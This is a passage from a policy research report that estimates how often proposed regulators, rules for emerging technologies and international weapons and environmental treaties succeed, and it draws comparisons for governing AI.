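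| Consumer protection agency | 1969 | No single event | Chamber of Commerce, food and household goods makers | Defeated 1978 | Would have argued for consumers before other agencies |
| Federal privacy agency | 1974 | Watergate, later Cambridge Analytica | Federal agencies, later technology companies | Not created | Would have overseen the use of personal data |
| Single food safety agency | 1990s | Contaminated hamburgers, 1993 | Existing agencies, parts of the food industry | Not created | Would have combined existing inspectors |
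| Department of Natural Resources | 1971 | No single event | Departments and committees losing programmes | Not created | Would have combined existing programmes |

The waiting times depend on a judgement about which proposal was the first serious one. The median for the eight successes is nine years, but counting the audit board's wait from Enron instead of Moss's bill would reduce the median to four. Like 50CAN's average time to a win, the median leaves out proposals that are still pending.

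The table can't show how likely a proposed agency is to be created, or how much a crisis raises the chance, because it leaves out most of the proposals and crises that didn't lead to a new agency. Its triggers were also identified in hindsight, like the earthquakes on Birkland's list.

Some conclusions need only examples, so the missing failures do not weaken them. A proposal can fail for decades and then pass, so a record of failed bills is a poor reason to rule out an AI regulator. The privacy and food safety cases show that a crisis does not guarantee a new agency. The proposed consumer agency lost in 1978 despite having the president's support, friendly leaders in Congress and a string of earlier votes in favour, so even that combination is not enough.

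Lewis's termination rates are reliable because they are based on a list of agencies tracked from their creation, which includes those later terminated.

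## What happened to attempts to govern biotechnology and other new technologies?

Most American regulators created in the last century began regulating industries that were already decades old. AI is newer, so attempts to govern other technologies in their early years may be a closer comparison.

The 16 cases here are one American and one European case (from either the EU or the United Kingdom) for each of eight technologies: recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops, human embryo research, human cloning, nanotechnology, online tracking, police facial recognition and cryptocurrency. Governments adopted binding rules within ten years in three cases (19 percent). They had at least partial or voluntary rules by then in 14 (88 percent).

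The ten years in these figures start when the technology first worked or first came into public use. A case counts as "binding" if, by the end of that period, the national government or the EU had adopted binding rules that applied to both public and private users and dealt with the main worry about the technology. It counts as "partial" if there were only guidelines or funding conditions, or if binding rules covered only some users or uses. Otherwise it counts as "none". Laws that only American states or cities adopted don't count, although some mattered a great deal.

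### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some feared they might accidentally create a germ that could cause an epidemic, especially because many experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to continue safely.

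According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Donald Fredrickson, the new director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had to turn their principles into detailed rules. NIH published its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. NIH funded most of the research, and scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their federal grants. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law partly because NIH could revise them more easily as evidence came in.

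Companies that took no federal money were a gap in this system, and accounts differ on how large the gap was. *Red Tape and DNA* (Chira, June 1978) reported that private industry could do the experiments without any restrictions. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) said most companies had chosen to comply, while the National Library of Medicine's history says the FDA and other agencies made them comply.

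Many members of Congress wanted a law. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private, and proposed a commission to study advances like theirs. The Senate passed Kennedy's bill in May 1976, but the House did not. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14 more bills between the publication of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Some would have required licences for the research, with fines of up to $50,000 and possible prison sentences. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described federal legislation covering industry laboratories as "impending", but none of the 14 bills passed.

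Much of the fight was over who should make the rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted recombinant DNA research for seven months, which infuriated many Harvard biologists. Harvard then lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones, Chira reported, and withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the override. Kennedy wanted local governments to remain free to set stricter standards. So the university and the senator both supported federal rules, but each objected to the other's version. (Supporters of AI legislation have since had the same argument about state laws.)

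Meanwhile the scientists were becoming less worried. At a conference in June 1977, 137 of them signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. By September 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin, so its benefits were easier to see. NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, after the experiments had caused no harm. Supporters of a law had perhaps two years when Congress was worried enough to pass one.

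Local governments acted more quickly. Spivak and colleagues list laws in Maryland and New York and rules in six towns. One of these towns, Cambridge, let the research resume under standards close to NIH's. Britain took a middle course. Its 1978 regulations required laboratories to notify the authorities of their work but left much of the detail on containment to official advice.

The failure of the federal bills was not obviously bad. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research produced no new epidemic germ. That could mean that the guidelines worked or that the danger was always small. Either way, a law would have added little.

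### Genetically modified crops

Scientists first reported genetically engineered plants in 1983. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing laws were broadly sufficient and divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Agriculture began requiring permits for many outdoor trials in 1987, using its powers over plant pests. The EPA took charge of plants that produce their own pesticides. Since 1992 the FDA has invited companies to consult it about the safety of new foods but has not generally required them to.

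In 1990 the European Community, which later became part of the EU, adopted a new law on genetically modified organisms. The directive required a risk assessment and official consent before anyone could release such an organism outdoors or put one on the market.

For several years the two systems seemed likely to produce similar results, since European authorities approved some crops. Then American modified soya reached European ports in late 1996, a few months after the British government had admitted a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal illness in people. Environmental groups, consumer groups and some farmers campaigned against the crops, and supermarkets began removing them from their own products. By 1999 enough governments were refusing to support new approvals that the process stopped until 2004. *Go Mobilize*, written for AI campaigners, studies these protests because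 modified crops, like AI, were a revolutionary and profitable technology that powerful companies were keen to deploy.

The 1990 directive gave the European campaigners a large advantage because companies needed official consent to sell a new crop. Opponents had only to persuade enough governments to withhold consent, whereas American campaigners had to persuade Congress to pass a new law. Defending existing policy was easier than changing it, as it was in the 98 Washington lobbying issues.

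American campaigners eventually won a labelling law for genetically modified food, though a weaker one than they wanted. Californians narrowly rejected mandatory labels in a 2012 referendum, but Vermont required them from July 2016. Food companies did not want a different label for each state, and within a month Congress had passed a national standard that overrode Vermont's and let companies put the information behind a scannable code. Vermont's law pushed Congress to act, whereas a dispute over local rules had helped to defeat the recombinant DNA bills.

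The American and European systems are both still changing. In December 2024 an American court struck down a 2020 rule that had exempted many modified plants from review. A year later, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones.

### Embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. The technique made it possible to study human embryos in the laboratory. Both Britain and the United States soon had an official proposal to limit the research to the first 14 days after fertilisation, but only Britain made it law.

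The American proposal came first. A federal Ethics Advisory Board published guidelines in 1979 that included the 14-day limit, and researchers with federal money needed the board's approval. Officials then moved the board's funds to a new commission, believing its role would move too, but it never did. As Spivak and colleagues explain, approval was still required but nobody could give it, so the government could not fund such research. Private clinics carried on without federal limits. Congress showed little interest in the technology itself. Of the 32 measures from 1977 to 1982 that mentioned IVF, 30 were really about abortion.

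In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority for embryo research and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos for it. A bill to ban the research won its first major vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, while scientists and patients campaigned for regulated research. In April 1990, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research under licence. The resulting law created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which in 2024 proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

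That vote in 1985 probably explains much of the scientists' enthusiasm for a law. If Parliament did nothing, the next attempt at a ban might succeed. American DNA researchers already had guidelines they found acceptable, so they lost nothing when the federal bills failed.

British embryo law has become a popular model for governing AI. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, uses it as one of three examples in the book *AI Needs You*, along with the space race and the early internet. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, finds these choices curious. Fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, which makes it easier to agree on limits. It is also easier for a laboratory to tell when an embryo is 14 days old than for a law to specify which AI models are dangerous enough to test.

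### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Congress held hearings the following month. Hardly anyone in Washington defended cloning a baby, so a ban should have been one of the easiest technology laws to pass.

Spivak and colleagues found seven bills from 1997 and 1998 that would have banned human cloning outright, none of which passed. The House approved bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate acted on neither. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research without starting a pregnancy. Opponents of embryo research wanted to ban cloning for both research and reproduction, while supporters would accept a ban only on reproduction, and neither side had the votes to get its version through the Senate.

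Britain banned human reproductive cloning in December 2001, within three weeks of a court ruling that exposed a gap in the existing law. Parliament could move that quickly because it had already allowed embryo research under licence, so the new law needed to deal only with reproduction.

Congress did restrict funding. Since 1996 its annual spending laws have carried the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, which bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones. Such riders are attached to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, and the same study's record of stem-cell legislation shows how much they can inflate a success rate. Of about 123 measures introduced between 1998 and mid-2015, 22 passed, or 18 percent. But 15 of those were spending bills carrying the amendment, two were simple resolutions, and President Bush vetoed two more. The remaining three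 make up 2.4 percent of the measures introduced, close to the rate for all bills in Congress.

More than a dozen states have passed their own bans on cloning. The feared trade in cloned babies never appeared, even where cloning remained legal. Spivak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of demand and to professional norms.

### Nanotechnology, online tracking, facial recognition and cryptocurrency

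Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, began to attract large government research budgets around 2000. The EPA started a voluntary reporting programme in 2008 and in 2017 required companies to report once on the nanomaterials they made. The EU adopted safety and labelling rules for nanomaterials in cosmetics in 2009, and in 2018 extended its general chemicals law to cover nanomaterials explicitly. Regulators first had to decide what counted as a nanomaterial. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), Faveri, Shank and colleagues use nanotechnology as one of four case studies and recommend that AI regulators settle definitions and ways of measuring early.

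The cookie, invented in 1994, let websites recognise returning visitors. The EU adopted a general data protection law in 1995, added rules on cookies in 2002, and passed the stricter General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it. The US Congress passed a law protecting the online privacy of children under 13 in 1998, but broader privacy bills failed, including prominent ones in 2022 and 2024. About 20 states had their own general privacy laws by the start of 2026, when those of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island took effect.

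Police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the faces of the crowd at the 2001 Super Bowl. Ten years later, neither Congress nor the EU had adopted rules aimed at police facial recognition. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019 and other cities followed, but bills in Congress to suspend federal use failed. Virginia largely prohibited local police from using the technology in 2021 but let them use it again in 2022. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. Britain, which has left the EU, was still consulting on a legal framework in early 2026.

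Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, began in 2009. The US Treasury announced in 2013 that existing rules against money laundering applied to exchanges, and the EU extended its own rules to them in 2018. The EU passed a general law for crypto companies in 2023, with a transition period for existing firms that ended in July 2026. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency. The industry had lobbied hard for it because clear rules would make its products more respectable, so a new law does not always mean that the people who wanted to restrain a technology succeeded.

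### The count

| Technology and first year | Place | Rules within ten years | Code | Later rules, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1973 | US | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Partial | Guidelines revised, no general statute |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973 | UK | Compulsory notification, 1978 | Partial | Binding European directive, 1990 |
| Modified crops, 1983 | US | Permits for many trials, 1987; voluntary food consultations, 1992 | Partial | Labelling law, 2016 |
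| Modified crops, 1983 | EU | Approval before release or sale, 1990 | Binding | Stricter rules from 2001; deal on gene-edited plants, 2025 |
| Embryo research, 1978 | US | Limits on federal funding, 1979 | Partial | Funding ban, 1996 |
| Embryo research, 1978 | UK | Voluntary licensing, 1985 | Partial | Binding law, 1990 |
| Human cloning, 1997 | US | Limits on federal funding | Partial | No federal ban |
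| Human cloning, 1997 | UK | Ban on reproductive cloning, 2001 | Binding | Ban kept |
| Nanotechnology, 2000 | US | Voluntary reporting, 2008 | Partial | One-time compulsory reporting, 2017 |
| Nanotechnology, 2000 | EU | Cosmetics rules, 2009 | Partial | Binding chemicals rules, 2018 |
| Online tracking, 1994 | US | Children's privacy law, 1998 | Partial | State laws from 2018 |
| Online tracking, 1994 | EU | Data protection and cookie rules, 1995 and 2002 | Binding | Stricter regulation, 2016 |
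| Police facial recognition, 2001 | US | No federal rules | None | City and state limits from 2019 |
| Police facial recognition, 2001 | EU | No specific rules | None | Binding limits, 2024 |
| Cryptocurrency, 2009 | US | Money-laundering rules applied, 2013 | Partial | Stablecoin law, 2025 |
| Cryptocurrency, 2009 | EU | Money-laundering rules extended, 2018 | Partial | Binding general law, 2023 |

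Three of the 16 cases (19 percent) count as successes under the strict definition, which requires binding rules. The lenient definition also accepts partial and voluntary rules, which adds 11 cases and brings the total to 14 (88 percent). The table is encouraging for a donor who would be satisfied with voluntary testing guidelines for AI, but a law that binds every developer is likely to be much harder to achieve.

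The strict rate also depends on a few debatable choices. British embryo law missed the deadline by two years, but would have met it if the ten years had started with Warnock's report. The EU's 2024 law would have narrowly met the deadline for facial recognition if the ten years had started around 2014, when a new kind of AI made the technology much more accurate. The American crop permits of 1987 could also reasonably count as binding rules. Together, these three changes would double the strict rate to 38 percent.

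The rate rises further over a longer period. By the end of 2025, all eight European cases had binding rules and none of the American ones did, so the overall rate was 50 percent. Some of these rules came very late, though. The EU took 14 years to pass a general law on cryptocurrency, which would be a long time to wait for a law on AI.

Sixteen cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent and randomly chosen, which they aren't, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4 to 46 percent. The American record of zero successes in eight attempts doesn't imply that federal rules are impossible, because eight failures in a row would happen about one time in 20 even if each attempt had a 31 percent chance of success.

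The table leaves out an American success that is easy to find. In December 2015, three years after scientists showed how to edit DNA with the tool CRISPR, Congress barred the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Private clinics need the FDA's permission too, so the ban would count as a binding rule. It was another rider on a spending law, and Congress has to renew it each year.

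### Why Europe regulated and the United States did not

The difference between the two halves of the table partly results from how the cases were picked. For each technology, the European entry is whichever of Britain or the EU had the better-known law, which biases that half towards success. The strict definition also favours Europe, which tends to write one general law for a technology, whereas the United States more often extends existing laws to cover it, as with genetically modified crops, or leaves the matter to the states.

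But the gap is too wide for selection alone to explain, and the American political system probably caused much of it. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass what it wants, while an American bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The House passed two cloning bans that would probably have become law in a system with one dominant chamber.

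A law can also fail at many points in the EU, yet the EU regulated more than the United States. One reason is that the EU exists largely to maintain a common market. When member states start writing different rules for a technology, the European Commission has a strong argument for a single set. Differences between American states' laws create similar pressure, as Vermont's labeling law did, but companies can also ask Congress to override state laws without putting much in their place.

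Older disputes mattered as well. In the United States, embryo research and cloning became part of the fight over abortion. Britain had fewer opponents of abortion, and they had less control over either main party. In the dispute over crops, mad cow disease had just given Europeans a reason to distrust official assurances about food.

Economic interests are a competing explanation. American companies led the world in modified crops and online advertising, so strict rules would have cost the United States more than Europe. This explanation fits those two technologies well but is less convincing for cloning, where there was no large industry to protect. Eight technologies and two political systems are too few to measure how much each cause contributed.

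The British and EU successes are therefore weak evidence of how Congress will respond to an American campaign. They are better evidence that the technologies could be regulated and that earlier laws can make later ones easier to pass.

### Collections of technologies that were held back

Some researchers have looked for cases in which people abandoned or delayed a technology, whether or not a law was involved. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes dozens in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay published by Verfassungsblog. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons known as "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun. The essay draws on a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which Maas says need further analysis.

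The research group AI Impacts has a narrower collection. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of harms that would fall mainly on others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group had investigated by October 2023: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists 11 "plausible" cases that the group had not yet investigated, including human genetic engineering and airships.

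In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts argues that strong social norms, especially when regulation backs them up, can stop a technology even when a great deal of money is at stake. It estimates that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth as much. Yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.

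The main doubt about geoengineering as a precedent is whether anyone had much incentive to pursue it. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them all for it. An AI company can sell access to its models, so it has far more to lose from restraint.

Neither collection can show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because both researchers looked for cases of restraint. The collections mostly leave out campaigns that tried to stop a technology and failed, just as the casebook of foundation successes that GiveWell reviewed left out failures.

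Maas argues that the historical record may instead understate how often restraint succeeds. Histories cover the weapons that governments built, but a weapon that was quietly cancelled may be recorded only in an archive. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they don't recognise the decision to abandon it as restraint. Forgotten cancellations make the count of successes too low and forgotten campaigns make the count of attempts too low, but nobody knows which omission is larger.

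Many of the cases on Maas's list would not count as successful campaigns. Some technologies lost their funding because they cost too much, and others were held back by quarrels between officials. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. By Maas's account, concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure was the main cause of restraint in only a few cases. Maas also warns that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier, such as a long and uncertain wait before any profitable use.

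The collections are still useful against the claim that nobody ever gives up a powerful technology, since one good counterexample refutes it. They can also suggest what to look for, such as whether a small number of scientists have great influence, as they did in geoengineering. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts. A similar taboo would be hard to establish in AI research because so many people and so much money are already behind it.

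The table of 16 cases has a milder version of the same flaw. It includes failures, but only well-known ones, and omits technologies that alarmed a few people and then dropped out of the news. A fairer count could start with the technologies that the Office of Technology Assessment studied for Congress between 1972 and 1995, because the office chose its subjects before anyone knew which ones Congress would regulate. Even that list would leave out technologies that never worried anyone in Congress enough to request a study.

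## How often do international agreements on dangerous technologies succeed?

A national law can't stop a company or an army in another country from building what the law forbids, so some campaigns aim for a treaty. They can fail at three points. Governments may never conclude a treaty, the states that matter most may refuse to join it, or those states may join and carry on as before. With $T$ for a concluded treaty, $J$ for the important states joining and $B$ for a change in behaviour, the chance of full success is

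$$P(T,J,B) = P(T)\,P(J \mid T)\,P(B \mid T,J)$$

Of seven well-known attempts since 1945, five produced a treaty. The leading powers joined four of those treaties, and three of the four clearly changed behaviour. Seven cases are far too few to give a reliable success rate, and studies of larger numbers of treaties disagree about how often treaties work.

### Why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons

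Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. That count even includes terms that the winners of a war imposed on the losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival learns where it is vulnerable. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

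A count of agreements can't give $P(T)$, because it leaves out the proposals that never became agreements. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, a dataset by Kreps, is closer to what we need to estimate a base rate. It lists the agreements that governments have proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that reached those stages.

### Nuclear weapons

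In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its own veto. The talks were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

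BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* finds reason for optimism in the plans of the 1940s, arguing that proposals that normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is in crisis. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it was the official policy of the most powerful country in the world.

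Ireland proposed the idea behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1958, and governments signed the treaty in 1968. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined at the start, but France and China waited until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

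Inspections did not detect every violation. Iraq, a party to the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and they learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty does not explain all of the difference. Kennedy's figure may have been too high, and American promises to defend West Germany and Japan gave both countries less reason to build a bomb.

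### Biological and chemical weapons

Diplomats had long discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with the biological ones first, because agreement on them looked easier. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention was ready for signature in 1972, only four years after Britain's proposal, partly because it required no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

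Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would fail to catch cheats and would also expose the secrets of defence laboratories and drug companies. The draft apparently had both of the faults that make up the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

Talks on chemical weapons ended in 1992, 24 years after Britain proposed negotiating chemical and biological weapons separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare their stockpiles and relevant factories and to admit inspectors. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and by July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Some members have violated the convention, including Syria, whose government used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013.

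According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements have had verification requirements, but only two major agreements on other weapons have had them since the Second World War. These are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and states have abandoned the latter.

A treaty can also lapse after working for years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes the recent expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

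### Landmines and autonomous weapons

In 1992 a group of charities began a campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines. Governments first discussed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to tighter restrictions. Canada then invited every government that wanted a ban to negotiate a separate treaty, which 122 states signed in December 1997.

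Leaving the forum that required consensus made the Mine Ban Treaty possible, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. Member states report on their own compliance each year, and the campaign for the ban publishes its own monitoring. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so the treaty clearly changed what many governments did. But restraint proved hardest to maintain where governments thought they might need the weapon. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

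Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, face the same choice of forum. Their campaign began in 2013, and states have discussed the subject under the same UN convention since 2014. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). That month a Peruvian ambassador proposed negotiations to produce a draft treaty by 2028.

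The convention's 128 members met in Geneva in November but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to do so. A group of experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters. The Swiss government, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

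Thirteen years after the campaign began, there is still no treaty. The 98 states could follow the example of the landmine campaign and write one without the others, but the states whose armies are most likely to use the weapons would probably not join.

Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the same forum banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) says the ban has worked remarkably well. But blinding lasers had much less military value than autonomous weapons do now.

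### Did substitutes make the ozone treaty succeed?

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The UN Environment Programme started work on an agreement in 1981. In 1985 governments signed a treaty that required no cuts, and in 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve the use of CFCs by 1999. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every country has joined the protocol, and members have ended about 99 percent of their production and use of the chemicals it controls.

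According to the common explanation, the Montreal Protocol was easy because substitutes were available and the main producers supported it. If so, both conditions should have been in place before the treaty was signed in September 1987.

Substitutes for CFCs were only partly available when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Manufacturers already had other propellants for spray cans, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For refrigerators and car air conditioning, the main substitute went on sale only in the early 1990s. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if rules created a market for them.

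The American producers endorsed international limits in September 1986, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise restrict them and leave their European competitors alone. But DuPont did not accept a full phase-out until March 1988, six months after the treaty. British and French producers opposed deep cuts for most of the negotiations, and the European Community supported them.

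The common explanation is therefore about half right. Negotiators had one large producer's qualified support and a good prospect of substitutes. The treaty then helped bring about the rest by assuring chemical companies that the new products would have customers.

The Montreal Protocol later added methyl bromide to the chemicals it controls, which provides another test with the same members and rules. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in soil, and for some crops the alternatives worked less well. This slowed the phase-out but did not prevent it, as American strawberry growers and others kept using the chemical under exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline.

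Trade restrictions and financial aid probably also contributed. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which made staying out costly. In 1990, members agreed on a fund to help poorer countries replace CFCs, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) found that assistance of this kind substantially increases participation in environmental treaties. We can't tell from one treaty how much each cause mattered.

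Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and no inspectors check their factories. This can work because CFCs are measurable in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI agreement could not rely on the same check, because sampling the atmosphere cannot detect a secret training run.

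### Counting the seven cases

| Attempt | Proposal to agreement | Verification | Leading powers joined? | Behaviour changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946, no agreement | Would have had unrestricted inspections | No treaty | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958–1968, 10 years | Inspections of states without nuclear weapons | Yes, but France and China only in 1992 | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968–1972, 4 years | None | Yes | Not in the Soviet Union |
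| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968–1992, 24 years | Declarations and inspections | Yes | Mostly |
| Montreal Protocol | 1981–1987, 6 years | Self-reporting, with independent measurements of the air | Yes | Yes |
| Landmine ban | 1992–1997, 5 years | Self-reporting and monitoring by campaigners | No | Among most members |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013, no agreement yet | None yet | No treaty | No |

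If "mostly" counts as a success, three of the seven attempts (43 percent) passed all three stages. The median time to agreement was six years, excluding autonomous weapons.

Judging a single case differently can change the success rate considerably. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements despite its violators, and counting it as a success here would raise the rate from 43 to 57 percent. These seven cases are also hand-picked, like the 16 technology cases. Even in a random sample of seven, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10 to 82 percent.

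The seven cases also overlap. The biological and chemical treaties came out of the same talks, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a second attempt at a problem the Baruch Plan had failed to solve. Treating each pair as one case leaves five cases. The success rate is then 60 percent if a pair counts as a success when either attempt succeeded, and 20 percent if both must have succeeded. Widening the search still leaves a small sample. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* covers the whole period since the First World War and has 22 cases.

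### Larger studies of whether treaties work

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review of treaties on other subjects, which they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among three or more countries and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

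The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic:

$$z = \frac{\text{estimated effect}}{\text{standard error}}$$

This makes the results comparable but discards the size of the effects. A 2 percent fall in pollution with a standard error of 1 point and a 20 percent fall with a standard error of 10 points both have a $z$ of 2. The pooled figure therefore shows whether researchers could detect an effect, not how large it was. An average near zero is compatible with some treaties working well and is not a failure rate. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

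Outside trade and finance, enforcement measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. That finding may not apply to arms inspections between military rivals, because a state that catches its rival cheating can rearm. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation restrains armies more than international disapproval does.

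Enforcement may also look more effective than it is, since governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Researchers have long debated the same selection problem with treaty membership. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that the problem is real but argue that a treaty can attract states that are inclined to comply and still change what they do.

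Studies of environmental regimes (treaties and the rules and institutions around them) are more favourable. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two projects. Miles and colleagues (2002) had a research team write case studies of 14 regimes and score them. Breitmeier, Young and Zürn (2006) asked experts to score 23 regimes, including those on ozone, whaling and the Rhine. Both projects concluded that regimes often make a difference. In the second, states met or exceeded a regime's requirements in 80 instances, and the experts thought the regime had a large effect on the states' behaviour in 52 (65 percent).

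The groups' methods explain their disagreement better than their subject matter does, because the review in the *Proceedings* found no measurable effect for environmental treaties either. Each group had to judge what would have happened without the treaty. The review used statistical comparisons, which work badly when nearly every country has joined, as with the Montreal Protocol. The regime projects asked experts to imagine a world without the regime, and people who have spent years studying a regime may overrate its importance.

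The studies also used different standards for success. An expert can credit a regime with moving states part of the way, while a statistical study may miss a modest change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regimes that Miles and colleagues studied averaged 0.66 for changing behaviour but 0.46 for solving the problem. It seems likely that many treaties change behaviour somewhat but far fewer solve the problem they address.

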